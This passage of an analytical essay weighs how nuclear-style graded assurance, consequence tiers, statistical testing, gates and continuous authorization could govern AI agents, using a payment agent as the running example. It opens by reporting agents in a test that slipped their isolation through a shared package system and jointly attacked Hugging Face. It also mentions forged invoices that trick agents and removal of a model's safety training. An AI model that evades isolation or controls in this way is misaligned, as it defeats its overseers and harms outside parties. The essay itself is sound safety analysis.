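A much larger case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated through a shared system for installing software packages. About 700 joined the attack, and together the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Permission to install packages must have looked fairly harmless for any single agent. In the Department of Energy's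 terms, the agents were never separate segments, because the package system connected them in a way nobody had accounted for.

### How far a high tier should spread

Liu and colleagues give a multi-agent system the highest tier of any agent in it. They reason that agents that direct others can easily carry the effects of a high-risk agent to a low-risk one. Because the rule raises every agent in the system to the same tier, it also covers effects that pass from low-risk agents to high-risk ones, which was the problem at Three Mile Island. But it can't give a system a higher tier than that of its riskiest agent, so it would miss a system of 20 low-risk agents whose combined effects cause a large loss.

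*Recursive Governance* keeps each agent's tier fixed and uses a graph to track failures. An arrow runs from one agent to another if the second uses the first's output. When an agent fails a test, the system blocks only the agents downstream of it. In a simulation with 17 agents, a trading agent's failure blocked six others, while the remaining ten kept working, including three in the top tier. Because blocking is separate from tiers, the system doesn't shut down an agent merely for being high-risk.

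This limits the damage after someone has detected a failure, but it does little to improve detection. Under the scheme, a bottom-tier agent needs only a check of its outputs, while a top-tier one also needs simulated attacks and tests of its tools. A bottom-tier agent that supplies account numbers to a top-tier one would still get only the output check. The simulation couldn't reveal this weakness because none of its four top-tier agents received anything from another agent.

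A third possibility is to raise only the agents that can influence a high-tier one. If $c(v)$ is the class of agent $v$ by itself, its adjusted class is

$$c'(v) = \max\{c(w) : w = v \text{ or an ungated path leads from } v \text{ to } w\}$$

An ungated path is a chain of arrows with no independent check along it. In an example finance office with six agents, the record keeper fails in the fifth column.

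| Agent | Uses output from | Own class | Highest class for all | If the record keeper fails | Raised only if it feeds a high class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail sorter | None | Low | High | Runs | High |
| Record keeper | Mail sorter | Low | High | Failed | High |
| Payer | Record keeper | High | High | Blocked | High |
| Report writer | Payer | Low | High | Blocked | Low |
| Scheduler | Mail sorter | Low | High | Runs | Low |
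| Policy search | None | Low | High if part of the system | Runs | Low |

The third rule raises the class of the mail sorter and the record keeper, the two agents that handled the forged letter. It leaves the report writer in the low class, which is reasonable as long as nobody makes payments from its reports. If someone did, the graph would need another arrow. A clerk's phone call placed between the record keeper and the payer would count as a gate, so the mail sorter and the record keeper could return to the low class. The call would need high rigor because the company would then rely on it.

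Strict inheritance adds a lot of checking in a company where most agents are connected. In the 17-agent simulation, 16 belong to one connected group. If that group counted as a single system, Liu and colleagues' rule would put 16 agents instead of 4 through the top tier's resource-intensive checks, including one that only feeds a status dashboard. Raising only the agents that feed a higher class would leave all 16 in their current tiers.

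More reviews would also make the important ones easier to miss. The Kemeny Commission found that more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident at Three Mile Island, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones.

The less demanding rule depends on a complete map of which agents can influence which others. The agents in the Hugging Face attack used a connection that wouldn't have been on any such map, and the NRC never found a way to list every hidden link in a plant. ISO 26262's default seems the safest starting point. Applied here, it gives all connected agents the highest class until someone shows that a failure in one can't spread to another. For the finance office, showing this might take little work. If five suppliers change banks in a month, the clerk has to make five phone calls. The company also has to block every other way for the record keeper to change an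 account that the payer uses.

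## Whether agents meet the conditions graded assurance relies on

To block every such route, the company has to know everything the record keeper can do. Plant operators usually know that about a pump. Engineers developed graded assurance for equipment like pumps, and it relies on six conditions:

1. The function is bounded, so engineers know what the system is for and where it will work.
2. Someone can list the ways it can fail.
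3. Records or tests show how often it fails.
4. The configuration stays fixed, so evidence about last year's system still describes this year's.
5. Safeguards fail independently of the system and of one another.
6. Someone other than the operator checks the consequence class.

Nuclear plants and aircraft don't always meet these conditions. The regulator hadn't inspected the Tokaimura plant for seven years before its accident, and Boeing changed MCAS after classifying it. But an AI agent can easily fail to meet any of the six without anyone breaking a rule.

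### Bounded functions and known failures

Lohn points out that the designers of a conventional automatic braking system decide in advance how it will respond to its sensors, so testers can check those decisions. An AI system works out its response in use, after testing. The company can limit the payment agent's actions by limiting its tools, but it can't limit the agent's inputs in the same way, because a supplier may write anything in an email.

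A test sample should at least resemble the work the agent will do. Existing collections of tests often don't match the conditions a system will meet in operation, and *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes techniques for matching them. The company could base its sample on last year's invoices, but that wouldn't work for forgeries, because a forger looks for whatever the sample left out.

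Listing the failures is even harder. *ASEval* (2026) tested the security of agents built on eleven models and found that their average failure rate rose from 22.9 to 47.4 percent when the tests also involved tools, stored data and multi-step tasks. A list compiled from simple text tests would have missed many of these failures.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, accept that developers may be unable to anticipate every failure. They estimate the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen. The classic estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

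$$\hat{R} = \frac{N_1}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of sessions so far and $N_1$ the number of kinds of failure that have appeared exactly once. If 1,000 test sessions reveal a dozen kinds of failure, five of them only once, the chance of a new kind next time is about 0.5 percent.

Li and colleagues replace this estimate with an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks it, so the developer can stop testing as soon as the limit is low enough. On records of real coding sessions, their limit was tighter than the standard one. But the limit counts all new kinds of failure equally, whether they lead to a misspelled supplier's name or an emptied account, so the company would still need consequence classes.

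### What 30,000 clean trials show

If an agent fails with probability $p$ on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below $p$, the company needs enough clean trials to push that chance down to 5 percent:

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

For a rate of 1 in 10,000, this comes to about 30,000 trials. If the agent fails once, the company needs about 47,400. At 100 payments a day, 30,000 would take 300 working days.

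Two papers from 1993 made the original argument that testing has such a limit. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software that may fail in only one of a billion ten-hour flights. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait about 114 years on average for a single failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed how little a clean record proves by itself. If an observer has no other reason to trust a program that has run for a time $t_0$ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time $t$ is

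$$P = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

An agent that has made 6,000 payments without a mistake therefore has only about an even chance of getting through the next 6,000.

These results don't rule out testing an office agent. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, checking even their flight standard would take only 1.3 years. The company could similarly replay 30,000 old invoices in a sandbox, with many copies of the agent working at once. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The limit is then doubt about the simulation and about the program that marks the answers right or wrong.

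The larger problem for the company is that a representative sample contains very few forgeries. If the company makes 25,000 payments a year and receives one forged invoice, 30,000 representative trials will include about one forgery. An agent that paid every forgery would fail once in 25,000 payments and still meet the target of 1 in 10,000. The company therefore needs a separate test for forgeries. To show that the agent misses fewer than 1 in 50, the test would require the agent to catch 149 planted forgeries in a row, and the result would apply only to the kinds of trick the testers had thought of.

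Attacks can also take several steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what a record of no successes shows about a dangerous task whose steps an agent must complete in order. In its example, the task has four steps and the agent fails all ten tests of each. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, this record supports 97.5 percent confidence that the chance of completing the task is at most 1 percent over 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress, the same record supports that claim over only 10 attempts.

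A forger keeps some progress if a changed account number stays in the supplier database. Restoring the database from a trusted copy every evening would erase that progress, so the same tests would support a stronger claim. The calculation assumes that a forger is no more likely to succeed in real use than in the prepared tests, and the tests can't confirm this.

Even a good analysis may be wrong, and that possibility can dominate the result. In Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, the example is a new airliner. The same arithmetic works for payments. Suppose the company is 90 percent sure that the agent's error rate is 1 in 10,000, but allows a 10 percent chance that the tests missed something and the rate is 1 in 100:

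$$0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.1 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0011$$

It should plan for an error rate of about 1 in 900. Adding a separate check helps more than running another batch of the same tests. If that check would hold errors to 1 in 1,000 even when the tests were wrong, the rate to plan for would fall to about 1 in 5,000.

A company can also be too strict to learn anything useful. The procedure in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) was meant to certify at least 80 percent of safe cases. It certified none, which is the only reason it never gave false assurance.

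### Updates, shared faults and outside checks

Test results apply only to the version tested. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit on how much worse it can make a program. They see only one way to regain confidence, which is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

A model update is a much bigger change than most repairs, because it can alter the agent's response to any input. The old trials are still a reason to expect good results, but they no longer support the figure of 1 in 10,000. If the vendor updates the model four times a year, the company needs 120,000 clean trials a year to keep claiming that rate, nearly five times the number of real payments it makes. A new tool also weakens the evidence, because none of the old trials included it and a mistake that used to be harmless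 may now cause harm. For example, an agent that misreads a supplier's name in a draft can send that draft once it has an email tool. If the agent also remembers earlier sessions, its configuration changes a little every day without anyone deciding to change it.

Independence is difficult to prove even for ordinary software. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't show that separately written programs fail independently at the very low rates aviation needs. Littlewood and Strigini give a reason to expect that they don't fail independently. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, the other is more likely to fail on it too. A well-made forgery is hard for both a clerk and an AI reviewer to detect, even if there is no common-cause failure in the records they consult.

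Lohn considers treating AI as an operator instead of as software, so that it would earn a licence through exams and supervised hours, as pilots do. This has some appeal for an agent that does a clerk's job. But copies of one model are much more likely than clerks to make the same mistake. On the other hand, testers can examine a single model far more thoroughly than they could examine every clerk.

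A company that classifies its own agent's actions doesn't meet the condition about outside checks, which has little to do with the technology. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, recall that nuclear regulators have sometimes been too close to the people promoting the industry. They want independent overseers with their own expertise in both nuclear engineering and AI. An auditor who had to ask the vendor how to test its agent would also be a weak check.

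### Moving the burden away from the model

The usual response to the testing limit is to rely less on the part that is hard to test. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however well its developers built it. Plant designers who need a lower rate must add a separate safety mechanism. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, similarly recommend designing a system so that engineers can prove things about it, with few interacting parts that fail in simple ways.

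This can require much less testing. If the company wants at most one bad payment in a million, testing the whole system directly would take about 3 million clean trials. But if a separate gate stops all but 1 in 10,000 bad requests, the agent only has to keep its bad requests below 1 in 100. The company could show both with about 30,000 clean trials of the gate and 300 of the agent, at slightly lower overall confidence. The saving disappears if the agent's bad requests tend to be the ones the gate misses.

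For a simple gate, the company may be able to replace most of the trials with a proof. Suppose a small program enforces the approved list of accounts and a daily limit of $90,000. A computer can check a proof that no sequence of requests gets around either rule. The proof would cover requests nobody had thought to test, and it would still hold after a model update because it does not depend on how the model behaves.

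Littlewood and Strigini stress that a proof covers a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that the description can be wrong. If the forger's account is already on the approved list, the gate will pay the forger even though it works as proved. In 1993 they knew of no application for which proof gave practically complete assurance. By 2011 the tools had improved, but they complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Like run-time assurance, proof also needs limits that someone can define, so it can't cover the wording of emails.

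### Letting authority rise and fall

Narrow gates limit the damage from outdated evidence, but they don't decide what the agent may do in the meantime. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes that authority should shrink when the evidence behind it stops applying, and recover when new evidence arrives. Whoever delegates the work sets a ceiling that the agent's authority can never exceed. Below the ceiling, a piece of evidence $e$ counts at time $t$ only if

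$$\text{Valid}(e, t) \land \text{Applicable}(e, X_t)$$

where $X_t$ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. A report of 30,000 clean trials is still valid after a model update, since the trials did take place, but it may no longer be applicable. The agent might then drop from making small payments alone to preparing them for a clerk, until it passed the tests again. Its authority could also shrink without any change to the agent, for example if the bank's fraud checks were out of service.

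Each change in authority gets a new version number. If an agent has permission to make a payment under version 41, and its authority is reduced while the payment is queued, the gate rejects the payment because version 42 is now in force. Without this check, the agent could keep using permissions it had already lost.

Shajari tested the idea only in financial trading, using scripted scenarios and a simulated broker. The prototype reduced and restored authority as the evidence changed, and it stopped outdated orders before they reached the broker. These tests show that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules would reduce losses in a real business, and Shajari makes no such claim for other fields. The method also depends on someone noticing changes. If a vendor updates a model without telling anyone, the old evidence will still appear to apply.

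### Should AI borrow from nuclear safety at all?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Many deal with weapons, arms races and treaties. A newer group looks at domestic safety regulation and is fairly optimistic. Its proposals include a strong outside regulator, reporting of accidents and near misses, and a requirement that developers show certain risks stay below preset limits.

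Critics of the nuclear analogy object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it changes quickly, that software is harder to monitor than uranium, and that people disagree about the risks. Monitoring is a bigger problem for a treaty than for a company that can log everything its own agent does. The objections about generality and speed are more serious here, because graded assurance relies on a system having a bounded function and a fixed configuration. Hatz answers that the comparison can be useful because of the differences, since they show which policies won't transfer. This is a good reason to study nuclear regulation, but it doesn't justify copying it.

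Verma and Williams raise doubts from within the nuclear field too, and expect that traditional safety cases will have difficulty providing the certainty that nuclear uses of AI require.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue nearly the opposite, that AI developers have borrowed too little. They find that safety cases for the most capable AI models mostly consist of an argument, made at release, that tests found no dangerous behaviour. Aircraft engineers rely on decisions made throughout development as well as on test flights, and they keep the safety case up to date until the aircraft is retired. Feakins and colleagues warn that without this history, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision without scrutinising it.

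They acknowledge that some of the work they criticize mentions earlier development and later monitoring, so the dispute is partly about emphasis. The criticism still applies strongly to a company that rents its model, because it can't see most of the vendor's training decisions. The company can keep a full history only of the parts it controls, such as the gate, the account limits and the clerk's procedures.

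### Forbidding full autonomy, or limiting access to models

Some researchers would rule out the highest level of autonomy whatever the evidence. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) describe five levels, from models whose output has no effect on what the program does next to models that write and run new code beyond constraints that people set in advance. They examined how autonomy affects values such as privacy, safety and accuracy, and concluded that risks to people grow as users give up control, partly because actions that seem safe separately can combine to cause harm. They found no clear benefit from full autonomy to justify these risks, and they favour semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control.

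They support this with a false alarm from 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The example supports the case for independent evidence at least as strongly as the case for human judgement, since an officer with only the faulty computer might have believed its warning.

Consequence tiers are mostly compatible with Mitchell and colleagues' position. A payment agent that can't change its own limits is semi-autonomous in their sense, even if nobody approves its small payments. Their position differs from graded regulation on whether better evidence could ever justify removing the last human control. They reviewed products and earlier research, so they identified plausible harms but didn't measure how often those harms occur.

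Another approach is to grade the model instead of the action. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three tiers of access. Anyone could use deliberately limited models for learning, registered users could use stronger ones for research and development, and only vetted organizations could use the most capable. Each model would be rated on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record. The highest of these ratings would set its tier, and an independent body would certify the result.

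Access tiers address a danger that the company's gates can't prevent. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can alter the model and run it without gates. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from a large open model for under $200, so tests of the original are weak evidence of how altered copies will behave. A very capable agent may also find ways around a gate that would stop a weaker one.

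But the tiers are too coarse to set permissions in an office. The same model can read an invoice or release $2 million, and a weak model with a payment tool can do more damage than a strong one without it. One kind of tier governs who may have a model and the other governs what it may do once they have it, so a government and a company could each use one. So far, MAIAM is a set of criteria that nobody has tried out.

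### The conditions one by one

The table compares an agent that has broad access to a company's systems with the payment agent behind a narrow gate.

| Condition | Agent with broad access | Payment agent behind a narrow gate |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded function | Fails | Holds for payments only if a separate program limits the payee and amount. Fails for the wording of emails |
| Known failure modes | Fails | Holds only for harms the gate can define, such as a payment to an unlisted account |
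| Failure data | Holds for frequent errors in stable work, fails for rare ones | Holds for routine mistakes. Holds for known kinds of forgery only with planted tests, and fails for new kinds |
| Fixed configuration | Fails | Holds only if the company controls updates to the model, instructions, tools and memory, and retests after each change |
| Independent safeguards | Fails if the checks share its model or data | Holds only if the gate uses records the agent can't change |
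| Outside check of the class | Fails if the company classifies its own agent | Holds only if someone independent, such as an auditor, can reject the company's classes |

Gates and planted tests can't supply failure data for a forgery that nobody has invented yet, so the company should set the balance in the agent's account as if such a forgery will one day succeed. If the company couldn't afford to lose $90,000, the balance is too high, no matter how many trials the agent has passed.
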